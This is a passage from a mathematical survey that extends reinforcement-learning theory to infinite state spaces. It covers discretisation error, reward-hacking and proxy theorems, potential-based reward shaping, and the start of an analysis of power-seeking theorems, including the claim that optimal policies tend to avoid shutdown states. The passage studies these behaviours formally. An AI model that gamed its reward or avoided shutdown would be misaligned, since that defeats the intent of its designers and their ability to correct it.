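These counts come from upper bounds, so fewer cells may suffice in a particular problem. However, Saldi and colleagues show that the error with n cells in d dimensions falls at the rate n^(−1/d), and that no better rate is possible in general. In their example, the agent's loss is the distance between its action and the state, and noise spreads the state over a region of d-dimensional space. A policy that is constant on each of n cells can use at most n actions, and n balls of radius ρ cover a volume at most proportional to nρ^d. The typical distance from the state to the nearest action is therefore at least of order n^(−1/d). This limit applies to policies that are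 constant on cells, but not to every way of representing a policy, because the optimal policy here copies the state, which a linear function can do exactly.

### Quantisation theorems

Convergence without a rate requires much less than Lipschitz continuity. Saldi and colleagues assume compact state and action spaces, a continuous reward and a weakly continuous kernel. They prove that the finite models' optimal policies then approach optimality in the original discounted problem, uniformly over starting states.

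The main difficulty is that a policy for the finite model must use one action throughout each cell, while an optimal policy for the original problem can use a different action at every state. The proof introduces an intermediate operator that takes the best action at each state and then averages the resulting values over each cell. By uniform continuity, an action that is best at one state is nearly best throughout a small enough cell, so this operator and the finite model's operator agree in the limit. The averaged functions jump at cell boundaries, and weak continuity does not guarantee that the Bellman operator maps such discontinuous functions to Borel functions. The proof therefore uses semianalytic functions, even though the original problem is continuous.

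On an unbounded space such as the real line, finitely many cells cannot all be small, so Kara and colleagues put everything outside a large compact region into one overflow cell. For bounded continuous rewards and weakly continuous kernels, the resulting policies still approach optimality, uniformly over any fixed compact set of starting states.

The sequence of cells an agent visits is generally not a Markov process. A walker that moves right by exactly 0.4 of a cell width per step crosses ten cells in 25 steps. If the finite model averages uniformly over each cell, the walker moves to the next cell with probability 0.4 at each step, so the crossing takes 25 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. If the model uses only the midpoints, the walker never leaves its first cell. Both errors disappear as the cells become small relative to the step. At any given cell size, however,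 a theorem about deterministic MDPs may not apply to the averaged model.

A finite theorem applies to the discretised models only if they satisfy all its hypotheses. For average reward, Saldi and colleagues choose conditions that the finite models inherit. One is minorisation, which in its simplest form requires a positive measure μ such that P(B | s,a) ≥ μ(B) for every set B, state s and action a. All next-state distributions then share a common part, much as in the earlier Doeblin condition, where a reset leads to one fixed state. Saldi and colleagues also require the kernel to be continuous in total variation. Under Lipschitz assumptions, the error is then of order n^(−1/d) · ln n.

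Recent work extends the theorems in several directions:

- **Unbounded spaces.** Biçer, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Quantizer Design for Finite Model Approximations, Model Learning, and Quantized Q-Learning*, obtain an explicit rate when the dynamics pull the m-th power of the state's size back down on average. With M cells the error falls as M^(−(1−1/m)/d). In four dimensions with m = 2, halving the bound takes 256 times as many cells, compared with 16 times on a compact space.
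- **Learning from exploration.** Biçer and colleagues also distinguish planning from learning. A planner can choose how to weight the states within a cell, but in Q-learning the weights depend on how often the exploration policy visits them. Their error bound still tends to zero.
- **Constraints and hidden states.** *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) derives rates when the constraint functions are Lipschitz as well. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) gives a rate in the cell diameter for partially observed problems.
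- **Continuous time.** *On the Approximation of Optimal Control in Regime-Switching Diffusions* (2026) approximates random processes that switch between several modes, and includes a convergence result for finite horizons. *Reinforcement Learning for Discounted and Ergodic Control of Diffusion Processes* (2026) obtains near-optimal learned policies under discounting. When it applies finite models directly to average reward, the values converge, but near-optimality of the policies needs further conditions, because the time-discretised process lacks minorisation.

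### When trajectories separate faster than discounting

The formula for L breaks down when γK₂ ≥ 1. Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, work out what remains for a fixed policy with a Lipschitz reward on a bounded space. Let K > 1 be the factor by which the distance between two trajectories can grow per step. Trajectories that start a distance d apart are far apart after about ln(1/d)/ln K steps. Discounting has by then reduced further rewards by the factor

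γ^(ln(1/d)/ln K) = d^β, where β = ln(1/γ)/ln K.

If γK > 1, then β < 1, and the values of two states at distance d differ by at most a constant times d^β. This condition, called Hölder continuity with exponent β, allows the value to change infinitely steeply. For example, the map x → 4x(1−x) on [0,1] with reward x has a value function that is nowhere differentiable whenever γ ≥ 1/2.

The same estimate holds for the optimal value function if the dynamics are deterministic and K bounds the growth of distances under every fixed sequence of actions. This is because an agent starting in one state can copy the actions chosen from the other. The discretisation error is then at most a constant times h^β/(1−γ). With K = 4 and γ = 0.9, β is about 0.076, so halving this bound requires cells about 9,000 times smaller in every dimension.

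Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, prove a similar result for how a deterministic policy's value depends on its parameters. In one of their examples, restated here for rewards, the state lies in [−1,1], the reward is −|s|, and the action becomes the next state, cut off at ±1. Under the policy a = 2s, a state that starts exactly at 0 stays there, and the total discounted reward is 0. From any other start, the state's distance from 0 doubles at each step until it reaches the edge. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward is about −3.9 from a start 0.001 away from 0, and still about −1.4 from a start one millionth away.

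But the optimal policy in this example always chooses 0, and the optimal value function is −|s|. With the action held fixed, the next state does not depend on the current one, so K₂ = 0 and the instability comes entirely from the policy. The discretisation bound for V therefore holds easily here, but a proof that compares the values of arbitrary policies at nearby states would fail.

Wang and colleagues estimated the objective's smoothness by randomly perturbing a policy's parameters and measuring how the variance of its value shrank with the size of the perturbation. At γ = 0.9, the result for an inverted pendulum was consistent with a smooth objective. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, the estimated Hölder exponent was about 0.43. Their theorem limits how rough the objective can be but does not show that it is rough, since a constant reward gives a smooth objective under any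 dynamics. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) illustrates similarly rough objectives in several MuJoCo tasks.

Noise can restore smoothness. Harder and Peitz show that adding Gaussian noise to the state at every step makes the value function differentiable if the reward is bounded and differentiable. Noise also helps with discretisation. Saldi and colleagues note that their rate does not need γK₂ < 1 if the kernel is Lipschitz in total variation. If K is the kernel's constant in that sense and rewards never exceed M in size, then V never exceeds M/(1−γ), and

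L ≤ K₁ + γKM/(1−γ).

If the next state is a mean with Lipschitz constant 1 plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01, K is about 80. With K₁ = M = 1 and γ = 0.9, the upper bound on L is about 720, which is finite but 72 times the value in the earlier example.

Smoothness can also be lost in the limit. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) observes that a problem with finitely many states has a smooth objective, while a chaotic continuous problem can have a fractal one. Proving that every discretised model has a differentiable objective therefore does not prove that the original problem has one. Policy gradient methods in effect smooth the objective, which often helps, but in a quadrotor task the optimum lies on a narrow spike that the smoothing removes.

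### What taking limits loses

Even if the values converge, other facts about the finite models may not carry over. In the settling chain, an agent in state n can continue for zero reward or settle for a reward of 1 − 1/n per step forever. If we truncate the chain at state N, where the agent must settle, the best policy continues until N and has average reward 1 − 1/N. These values tend to 1 as N grows, which is the supremum for the full chain. But the best policy continues in state n whenever N > n, so the best policies converge state by state to "always continue", which has average reward 0.

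Each of these statements is true for every truncated chain and false for the full one:

- Some policy is optimal.
- The optimal value is strictly less than 1.
- Exactly one deterministic stationary policy is optimal.

The truncated policies are near-optimal in the full chain if the agent also settles in every state beyond N, but their limit is not. The theorem for average reward does not apply because the chain has no minorising measure. Discounting removes the problem. At γ = 0.99, settling in state 10 is optimal from state 1, so truncating at any N ≥ 10 does not change the value of state 1.

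Even with compactness and discounting, some claims about finite grids do not carry over to the limit. Suppose an agent chooses a number a in [0,1] once and earns |a − 1/2|. Both 0 and 1 are optimal. If a grid includes only one of these endpoints, that endpoint is its only optimal action. If we refine the grid while alternating which endpoint it includes, the values converge to 1/2, but the optimal action keeps switching between 0 and 1, and every grid has one optimal action instead of two.

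Non-strict inequalities between values pass to the limit. If Vₙ ≤ Wₙ in every finite model, Vₙ → V and Wₙ → W, then V ≤ W. A strict inequality Vₙ < Wₙ gives only V ≤ W, unless a single margin δ > 0 satisfies Vₙ ≤ Wₙ − δ for all n. If the claim covers every policy, we also need policies in the finite models whose values approximate the value of each policy in the original problem. If the claim is that a reward function or policy with a given property exists, the examples from the finite models need a limit, and that limit must also have the property.

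Claims involving counts, strict inequalities or named policies need a separate argument or a new formulation. For instance, "the optimal agent eventually settles" is true in every truncated chain but is meaningless in the full chain, which has no optimal policy. A quantitative version holds in both: any policy with an average reward of at least 1 − ε settles with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds because an agent receives less than 1 per step after settling and nothing if it never settles, so its average reward cannot exceed its probability of settling.

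## Testing the theorems on reward hacking and reward shaping

Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on its reward function but badly on the goal its designers intended. The theorems in this section compare how two reward functions, or two models of the environment, rank policies. Most of them concern expected discounted reward from one fixed distribution of starting states, which makes them easier to extend to general state spaces than theorems about what optimal policies do. For a policy π, J₁(π) and J₂(π) denote this expected discounted reward under reward functions R₁ and R₂.

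### Hackable pairs of reward functions

Skalse and colleagues call R₁ and R₂ hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward function and a true one are hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. A pair is unhackable for an uninteresting reason if either function is trivial on the set, meaning that every policy in it has the same expected reward, or if the two functions are equivalent, meaning that they rank the policies in the same order, ties included.

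In one of their examples, a robot decides which of three rooms to clean. The true reward is the number of clean rooms, and the proxy ignores the kitchen. If the robot can't randomise, the pair is unhackable, because a policy with a lower proxy reward cleans at least one fewer of the other two rooms, and cleaning the kitchen adds at most 1 to the true reward. If the robot can randomise, the pair is hackable. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both rewards, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time earns a true reward of 1.5 and a proxy reward of 0.5.

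Their Theorem 1 generalises this observation. In a finite MDP, if a set Π of stationary policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are non-trivial and unhackable on Π are equivalent on Π. The theorem applies to the set of all stationary policies, the set of policies within ε of optimal, and the set of nearly deterministic policies, which give some action a probability of at least δ in every state, for a fixed δ < 1.

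### Where the finite proof uses dimension

In a finite MDP, a stationary policy is a list of action probabilities. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so |S|(|A|−1) numbers describe the policy. Skalse and colleagues show that the occupancy measures lie in a space of the same dimension. The map from policies to occupancy measures is continuous. It is also injective on an open set of policies, because every policy in the set visits every state and takes every action with positive probability. Invariance of domain, a theorem of topology, then implies that the map sends open subsets of this set to open sets.

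The occupancy measures of the policy set therefore include a small ball, on which J₁ and J₂ are both linear. If their level sets through the centre differed, some small step from the centre would raise one and lower the other. So the level sets must coincide, and by linearity the agreement extends to the whole policy set.

On an infinite state space there are no finite dimensions to match, and invariance of domain is false. For example, the shift that puts a 0 in front of a sequence is continuous and injective, but its image contains no ball. Also, with a continuum of actions, no policy can give every action positive probability.

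Skalse and colleagues' simpler argument for policies with memory mixes a best policy with a worst one. Neither policy has to exist on a general space, but mixing policies still works.

### A proof for all policies on any Borel space

We assume Borel spaces, a Borel kernel, bounded Borel rewards and γ < 1. Each policy π gives a point (J₁(π), J₂(π)) in the plane, and K is the set of all these points.

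We first show that K is convex. Given two policies π and π′, suppose the agent tosses a biased coin at the start, then follows π with probability λ and π′ otherwise. Its expected rewards are the corresponding weighted averages. A policy in our sense can't depend on the coin, but one that depends only on the history can produce the same distribution over histories. At each step, it mixes the two policies' next-action distributions, weighting each by the probability, given the history so far, that the coin chose that policy. So K contains the whole segment between the two policies' points. In other words, the occupancy measures form a convex set, and K is its image under a linear map.

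There are now two cases.

- **K contains a disc.** Let (x, y) be its centre. For small d > 0, K contains the points (x+d, y−d) and (x−d, y+d). R₁ and R₂ rank the corresponding policies in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable.
- **K contains no disc.** K then lies on a line, because three points off a common line would span a triangle inside K. If the line is vertical, R₁ is trivial, and if it is horizontal, R₂ is trivial. If it slopes downwards, any two distinct points give a hackable pair of policies. The only remaining possibility is an upward slope, which means J₂ = aJ₁ + b with a > 0.

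Two non-trivial unhackable reward functions are therefore equivalent on the set of all policies. The proof doesn't require continuity, compactness, or the existence of an optimal policy. The result also holds for stationary policies, because every policy has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy, as Laroche and colleagues show. Rewards may be unbounded if every policy's expected reward is finite under both functions.

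The theorem can fail for average reward. Suppose the agent chooses once between left and right, possibly at random, and never acts again. The steps that follow are divided into phases, each far longer than all the earlier ones together (the k-th phase could end at step k!, for example). Under R₁, the reward per step alternates by phase between 1 on the left only and 1 on the right only. Under R₂, it repeats a cycle of four phases: 1 on the left only, 1/4 on both sides, 1 on the right only, and 1/4 on both sides.

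By the end of a long phase, the running average is close to that phase's payment. An agent that goes left with probability p therefore has average rewards, defined as lower limits, of

J₁ = min(p, 1−p) and J₂ = min(p, 1−p, 1/4).

So J₂ = min(J₁, 1/4). The two reward functions never rank policies in opposite orders, and neither is trivial, but they are not equivalent. The convexity proof fails because the lower limit of a mixture can exceed the mixture of the lower limits.

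### Near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies

Theorem 1 also covers smaller policy sets, but on a general space, whether such a set contains an open set depends on the topology. Suppose there is one state and the actions are the numbers in [0,1]. A uniform choice from a fine grid is close to a uniform choice from the whole interval when compared by expected values of continuous functions, but the two policies are as far apart as possible in total variation. A small total-variation ball around the uniform policy therefore contains no set that is open in the weaker topology.

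We can replace openness with a condition on mixtures. Suppose there are a policy π₀ and a number t > 0 such that, for every policy π, the set contains a policy with the same occupancy measure as the mixture that follows π with probability t and π₀ otherwise. The set's points in the plane then include a shrunken copy of K. This copy contains a disc exactly when K does, and if K lies on a line, the copy lies on the same line. So if two reward functions are non-trivial over all policies and unhackable on the smaller set, they are equivalent over all policies.

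The policies within ε of optimal for the proxy satisfy this condition. If π₀ is within ε/2 of the supremum, we can choose t small enough that mixing any other policy into π₀ with weight t lowers the proxy return by at most another ε/2. So considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not rule out hackability on general state spaces either.

Nearly deterministic policies need a separate argument. With a continuum of actions, the original definition of these policies excludes every Gaussian policy, because a Gaussian gives each action probability zero. But we can fix a deterministic policy φ and let the agent deviate from it with probability at most 1 − δ in each state. This is a linear constraint on occupancy measures, so the occupancy measures of the permitted policies again form a convex set. If the rewards are non-trivial and unhackable on this set, then J₂ = aJ₁ + b on it.

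This relation extends to every policy. Under the reward R₂ − aR₁, all permitted policies have the same return. If some policy π had a different return, switching from φ to π at some step t would change the return on average. A permitted policy with memory can attempt to follow π through step t, and succeeds with probability (1−δ)^(t+1). Its return would then also change, which contradicts all permitted policies having the same return.

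### Deterministic policies and finite lists

A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies. Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues applies to any finite policy set with at least two different occupancy measures. It shows that for every R₁ there is a non-trivial R₂ that is unhackable with respect to R₁ but not equivalent to it. The proof changes the reward continuously from R₁ to −R₁ and stops when a strict inequality between the values of two policies first becomes an equality. This argument can fail with infinitely many policies, because there may be no first time at which this happens.

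*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the hypothesis that the occupancy measures do not all lie on one line. This is necessary because, with only two policies, any non-trivial R₂ ranks them either as R₁ does or in reverse, so it is equivalent to R₁ or hackable. With three policies whose occupancy measures are not on one line, a reward function must satisfy at least two independent linear conditions to be trivial, so the path from R₁ to −R₁ can avoid the trivial functions.

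The corrected theorem holds on any Borel space, since its proof requires only that the policy set be finite. It applies, for instance, to a list of saved versions of a neural network. But the set of all deterministic policies is usually infinite on a general space, and noise can make it as rich as the set of all policies.

An MDP is atomless if neither the starting distribution nor any next-state distribution gives positive probability to a single state. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) proves that in a discounted atomless MDP with finitely many bounded reward functions, every policy can be matched by a deterministic stationary policy with the same expected reward under each function. Deterministic policies therefore produce the whole set K, and non-trivial unhackable rewards are equivalent on deterministic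 policies too.

A deterministic policy can use the state in place of a coin flip. Suppose the state s is uniform on [0,1] and the agent chooses once between acting and waiting. Acting earns s under R₁ and 1 under R₂, and waiting earns nothing. A policy that acts with probability 1/2 in every state earns an expected 1/4 under R₁ and 1/2 under R₂. So does the deterministic policy that acts exactly when s is between 1/4 and 3/4. Feinberg and Piunovskiy point out that the one-step version of their theorem is Lyapunov's convexity theorem for vector measures. The multi-step proof is much harder because changing the action in some states also changes which states the agent visits later.

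Gaussian noise on every coordinate of the state makes the transitions atomless. A deterministic simulator does not qualify.

Skalse and colleagues suggest constrained reinforcement learning as one alternative to relying on a single reward function. The agent then maximises one expected reward while keeping others above set limits. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2018) proves that such a problem has an optimal stationary policy if some policy meets the constraints, the action sets are compact, and suitable continuity and growth conditions hold. The policy may have to randomise, but in an atomless MDP a deterministic one is enough.

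### Neural network policies

The policies that a fixed network architecture can represent need not form an open or convex set, so Theorem 1 may fail for them. Suppose the actions are the numbers in [0,1], with R₁ = a and R₂ = min(a, 1/2), and the network outputs a single number regardless of the state, so each policy always takes the same action. On these policies J₂ never falls when J₁ rises, so the pair is unhackable, although neither reward is trivial and the two are not equivalent.

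Now suppose the environment draws a new state uniformly from [0,1] at each step, and the network takes it as input. Choosing 1 on 60% of the states and 0 on the rest earns an average of 0.6 per step under R₁ and 0.3 under R₂. Always choosing 1/2 earns 0.5 under both, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders and the pair is hackable. A continuous network can't represent the jump from 0 to 1 exactly, but a steep enough one approximates it closely enough to preserve both rankings.

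Hackability is defined by strict inequalities between expected rewards, and these still hold after small enough errors. So if a class of networks can approximate the expected rewards of every policy arbitrarily closely, any pair of reward functions that is hackable over all policies is also hackable on that class. Training might not find the harmful policies, however, and Skalse and colleagues emphasise that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

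### Imperfect world models

A planner with the right reward function can still prefer the worse of two policies if its model of the environment is inaccurate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two transition models exploitable on a set of policies if they rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders under the same reward function. In finite MDPs, any two models that are non-trivial and not equivalent are exploitable on every policy set that contains an open set.

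For policies with memory, the convexity proof extends this result to Borel spaces. J₁ and J₂ now denote the expected rewards under the two models. The coin argument works for both at once because the transition probabilities cancel, so the probability that the coin selected π, given the history, depends only on the policies' action probabilities. This argument requires policies that remember past actions, but the paper's definition of a non-stationary policy allows only a clock.

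Stationary policies are harder, because the stationary policy that matches a mixture under one model may not match it under the other. The paper instead starts from the linear equations that a finite MDP's value function solves. By Cramer's rule, the solution is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. Such functions are analytic, so an equation between them that holds on a small open set holds everywhere. If the gradients of J₁ and J₂ point in different directions at some policy in the set, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. If they point in the same direction throughout the set, the two models are equivalent.

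With infinitely many states there is no finite determinant, but for bounded rewards the value is still analytic along the line between two stationary policies, because discounting makes the relevant power series converge. The proof also relies on the lemma by Skalse and colleagues that uses invariance of domain, so analyticity alone is not enough to extend it to infinitely many states. The paper leaves continuous and partially observable problems to future work.

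Restricting the policy set to a finite list helps less with transition models than with reward functions. The paper gives an example with three policies. One earns 1 at every step, one earns 0 at every step, and the third always has a return strictly in between. Their ranking is the same under every transition model, so no two models are unexploitable without being equivalent.

Another result in the paper needs a small change. If two models are exploitable through policies π and π′, there is a second reward function that makes the original reward hackable under the first model. In the finite case, this second reward is the difference between the two occupancy measures. On a continuous space, that difference is a signed measure, not a function of states and actions, so we can instead use a reward of 1 on a set where the occupancy measure of π′ exceeds that of π, and 0 elsewhere.

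### The safe horizon

Small disagreements between models may not matter, so the paper also defines a pair as ε-exploitable if the models disagree about some pair of policies by more than ε in each direction. Let rewards lie in [0,1], and let δ > 0 be the largest total variation distance between the two models' next-state distributions. The pair is not ε-exploitable if the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most

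H(ε,δ) = [ 1 + ε + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2.

This result carries over to Borel spaces if we replace the largest distance by the supremum. To see why, run the same policy in both models and couple the two runs so that they stay together with probability at least 1 − δ at each step. Until they separate, their rewards are identical, and afterwards they differ by at most 1 per step. The policy's values therefore differ by at most

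Σₜ γ^t (1 − (1−δ)^t) = 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ)).

If the models disagreed about two policies by more than ε in each direction, this bound would exceed ε. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for 1/(1−γ) gives the formula for H.

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the safe horizon is about 3.7 steps, which corresponds to γ = 0.73. The bound is nearly useless for deterministic dynamics. If a model predicts a robot's next position with an error of one micrometre, the true and predicted distributions are concentrated at different points, so δ = 1 and the safe horizon drops to 1.1 steps.

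Noise helps here too. If both models add one-dimensional Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, and their means differ by at most 1% of that standard deviation, then δ is about 0.004 and the safe horizon is about 5.6 steps. A bound based on the distance between predicted states would avoid the problem with deterministic models, but it requires the policy's value function to be Lipschitz, and an unstable policy's value function may not be.

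### Correlated proxies

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider the definition of an unhackable proxy too restrictive to be useful. They compare policies with a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require the proxy to have correlation r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Such a proxy is hackable if some policy optimal for it earns less true reward than the base policy.

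On infinite spaces, this definition needs to use ε-optimal policies, because an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose action n = 1, 2, 3, … has proxy reward 1 − 1/n, and the true reward is the same up to n = 100 and 0 after that. If the base policy chooses uniformly from the first 100 actions, the two rewards are perfectly correlated under it. Every policy whose expected proxy reward is within 0.005 of the supremum, 1, takes actions above 100 at least half the time, and choosing action 200 every time earns no true reward. But no policy attains the supremum, so the proxy isn't hackable under the definition.

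Their main theorem bounds the damage for any policy π, optimal or not. Let G be the gain in true reward per step over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the true reward under the base policy, and let G̃ be the corresponding gain in proxy reward. The theorem states that

G ≥ (1/r) · [ G̃ − √((1−r²) · χ²) ],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the normalised occupancy measures of π and the base policy. If w is the density of π's occupancy measure with respect to the base policy's, then χ² is the variance of w under the base policy.

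Laidlaw and colleagues assume finite spaces but remark that their results easily generalise, which is true of the inequality. Let Z and Z̃ be the true and proxy rewards, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Then Z̃ = rZ + √(1−r²)·Y, where Y also has mean 0 and variance 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expectation of Y under π is at most √χ². Taking expectations under π and solving for the expectation of Z gives the theorem. The proof works on any measurable space if the variances are positive and finite and the density w exists.

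The condition on w can easily fail when actions are continuous. Suppose the base policy draws torques from a Gaussian and the optimised policy outputs a single torque in each state. The base policy gives these exact torques probability zero, so w doesn't exist, χ² is infinite by convention, and the bound is vacuous. In a finite problem, a base policy that gives every action positive probability in every state avoids this. The theorem therefore covers a language model with capped output length if the base policy gives every token positive probability, although χ² may be very large.

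Even without an exact singularity, the divergence can be large. In a one-step problem, let both policies draw an action from Gaussians with the same mean, where the base policy has standard deviation σ and the optimised one has s. Then

χ² = σ² / (s·√(2σ² − s²)) − 1

if s < √2·σ, and χ² is infinite otherwise. Shrinking the exploration noise by a factor of 100 gives χ² ≈ 70 for one torque and about 10^11 for six independent torques. An agent that only becomes more precise can thus lose the guarantee.

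Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a version for occupancy measures over states alone, which applies if the reward doesn't depend on the action. Two deterministic policies whose actions never coincide can still have overlapping state distributions if the dynamics are noisy, but the distributions may not overlap if the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed.

In the experiments, a second network estimates the density ratio between the two policies. Its finite outputs can't represent an infinite divergence, so a penalty based on them doesn't show that the bound holds. The penalty still worked well in practice. In a simulator of insulin treatment, the base policy had a true reward of about −73,000, and training on the proxy alone lowered it to −599,000. The best penalty on the divergence between state-action occupancy measures raised it to −48,000, close to the −43,000 from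 training on the true reward. Penalising the divergence between action distributions gave about −75,000, no better than the base policy.

### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping adds an extra reward to speed up learning, and can accidentally cause reward hacking. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained to ride a bicycle. The agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles.

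Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid such loopholes. Choose a function Φ of the state, the potential, and add

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. In a finite discounted MDP, the shaped problem has exactly the same optimal policies as the original. The usual proof subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for the value of each action. The result is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, so the shaped values must be the old values minus Φ. That last step assumes that the equation has only one solution.

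A direct calculation shows what the theorem needs on a general space. Over n steps the discounted shaping rewards telescope to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If Φ is bounded and measurable, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows, so shaping lowers every policy's value by Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies from each starting state, including policies with memory, even if no optimal policy exists. It follows that shaping also preserves ε-optimal policies and any optimal ones.

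With an unbounded potential, shaping can make the worst policy optimal. Suppose that in state n = 0, 1, 2, … the agent can stop for a reward of 1 or continue to state n+1 for a reward of 0. From state 0, stopping at once is optimal and never stopping is worst. Let Φ(n) = 2γ^(−n), and let the potential be 0 after stopping. The shaping reward for continuing is

γ · 2γ^(−(n+1)) − 2γ^(−n) = 0,

while stopping in state n now earns 1 − 2γ^(−n). From state 0, stopping in state n is therefore worth γⁿ − 2 in the shaped problem. This is at most −1, whereas never stopping is worth 0.

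The shaped Bellman equation has at least two solutions here. One is the old value minus the potential, 1 − 2γ^(−n), which would be the shaped value if the finite proof applied. The other is 0, the actual shaped value. The reversal occurs because an agent that never stops has a leftover term, γⁿΦ(n), that equals 2 at every n.

Bounding the shaping rewards on the transitions that can occur doesn't solve the problem. In the language task, each text has only one predecessor, so we can set Φ to 0 for the empty text and define

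Φ(s′) = (F(s,s′) + Φ(s)) / γ

for each longer text s′. Any extra reward F then has the potential-based form. If texts can grow forever and the theorem held without a condition on Φ, all reward functions on this task would have the same optimal policies. The potential defined this way can grow like γ^(−t) with the length t of the text, just fast enough to cancel the discounting.

A potential Φ is harmless if it grows slowly enough that |Φ| ≤ c·w for some constant c and some weight function w that meets the earlier growth condition for unbounded rewards, γβ < 1. The leftover term is then at most c(γβ)ⁿw(s₀) in expectation, which tends to 0. For example, the distance to a goal is a safe potential under discounting if the agent can move only a bounded distance per step.

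Without discounting, a bounded potential adds nothing to the long-run average reward, but even one that grows linearly over time can change which policy is best. If Φ is a robot's forward position, the undiscounted shaping reward Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is the distance the robot covers in a step, and its long-run average is the robot's average speed. The forward reward in Half Cheetah has this form, up to a constant factor, and is the main objective of the task.

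When an episode ends after T steps, the shaped return includes a leftover term γ^TΦ(s_T), even in a finite problem. The agent then gains by finishing in a state with high potential. Designers can prevent this by setting the potential to 0 at the end of the episode.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) states as follows: potential-based shaping is the only additive change of reward that preserves the optimal policies under arbitrary dynamics. This carries over to infinite spaces, because a shaping reward that isn't potential-based already fails to be so on some finite set of states, and we can choose dynamics that stay within that set. If the dynamics may also keep a state in place, then F(s,s) = −(1−γ)Φ(s), so a shaping reward that is bounded on all conceivable transitions has a bounded potential. This conclusion doesn't apply to the language task, because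 no text ever returns to itself.

Ng and colleagues suggested using the optimal value function as the potential. It is bounded when rewards are bounded, and the telescoping argument applies even if the function is only universally measurable, as in Luzin's example. But using it requires solving the problem first, so *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) builds the potential during learning. If the potential changes from step to step, the sum still telescopes when the shaping reward is γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ), but not in general when both terms use the same version of Φ. On an unbounded state space, a network's estimate may be unbounded. With rewards in [0,1], clipping the estimate to the range from 0 to 1/(1−γ) makes the leftover term vanish.

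## Testing the power-seeking theorems

The power-seeking theorems fix an environment and describe what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions, whereas the theorems on reward hacking compare two given reward functions. The power-seeking theorems depend more heavily on finiteness because they require an optimal policy for each reward function, a probability distribution over reward functions, and a way to count reward functions.

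### What the theorems claim

Turner and colleagues start with a finite MDP that has no reward yet. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, and D is a probability distribution over bounded reward functions. With V_R for the value function under R, they define

POWER_D(s,γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V_R(s) − R(s)],

where the expectation is over R drawn from D. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the factor (1−γ)/γ puts the result on a per-step scale. An action seeks more POWER than another if the expected POWER of the next state is at least as high.

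Which states have high POWER depends on D. If every reward function drawn from D rewards only shutdown, the shutdown state has maximal POWER. To get a claim that holds for every D, Turner and colleagues use the orbit of D, which is the set of distributions that result from permuting which states get which rewards. An inequality f ≥ g holds "for most distributions" if, in the orbit of every D, at least as many elements satisfy f > g as satisfy f < g. D may put all its probability on one reward function, so the results also cover a known reward function.

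For an action a in state s, let F_a be the set of state occupancy measures that deterministic stationary policies can produce from s if they take a there. F_a contains a copy of F_b if some involution, meaning a permutation that undoes itself, maps F_b into F_a. Proposition 6.9 assumes that F_a contains a copy of F_b and draws two conclusions, for every discount factor:

- If the agent cannot return to s after taking b, then a seeks at least as much POWER as b for most distributions.
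- If the agent can reach the states behind a and b only by taking a, b or an equivalent action in s, then a is at least as likely to be optimal as b for most distributions.

If *a* also offers an option that lies outside the copy and is uniquely best for some reward function, the reverse claims fail for 0 < γ < 1.

Theorem 6.13 concerns average reward. In place of occupancy measures, it uses the limits of (1−γ) times those measures as γ tends to 1, which give the long-run share of time spent in each state. Suppose a set X of these limits contains a copy of a set Y, and the other undominated limits share no states with X or Y. Then, for most distributions over reward functions, average-optimal policies end up in X at least as often as in Y. A corollary is that these policies tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay forever, and shutdown is usually such a state.

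An action can lead to higher POWER and still be unlikely to be optimal. In one small example with independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, an action leads to a POWER of 3/4 instead of 2/3 but is optimal with probability only 1/3. Turner and colleagues expect their key conclusions to generalise beyond optimal policies in finite MDPs.

The core of the proofs is a pairing. Let W_a(R) be the best discounted reward the agent can collect after taking a, and let R∘φ be the reward function that gives each state s the reward R(φ(s)). Because F_a contains a copy of F_b, anything the agent can earn through b under R, it can earn through a under R∘φ, and the same holds with R and R∘φ exchanged. So if b beats a under R, then

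W_a(R∘φ) ≥ W_b(R) > W_a(R) ≥ W_b(R∘φ),

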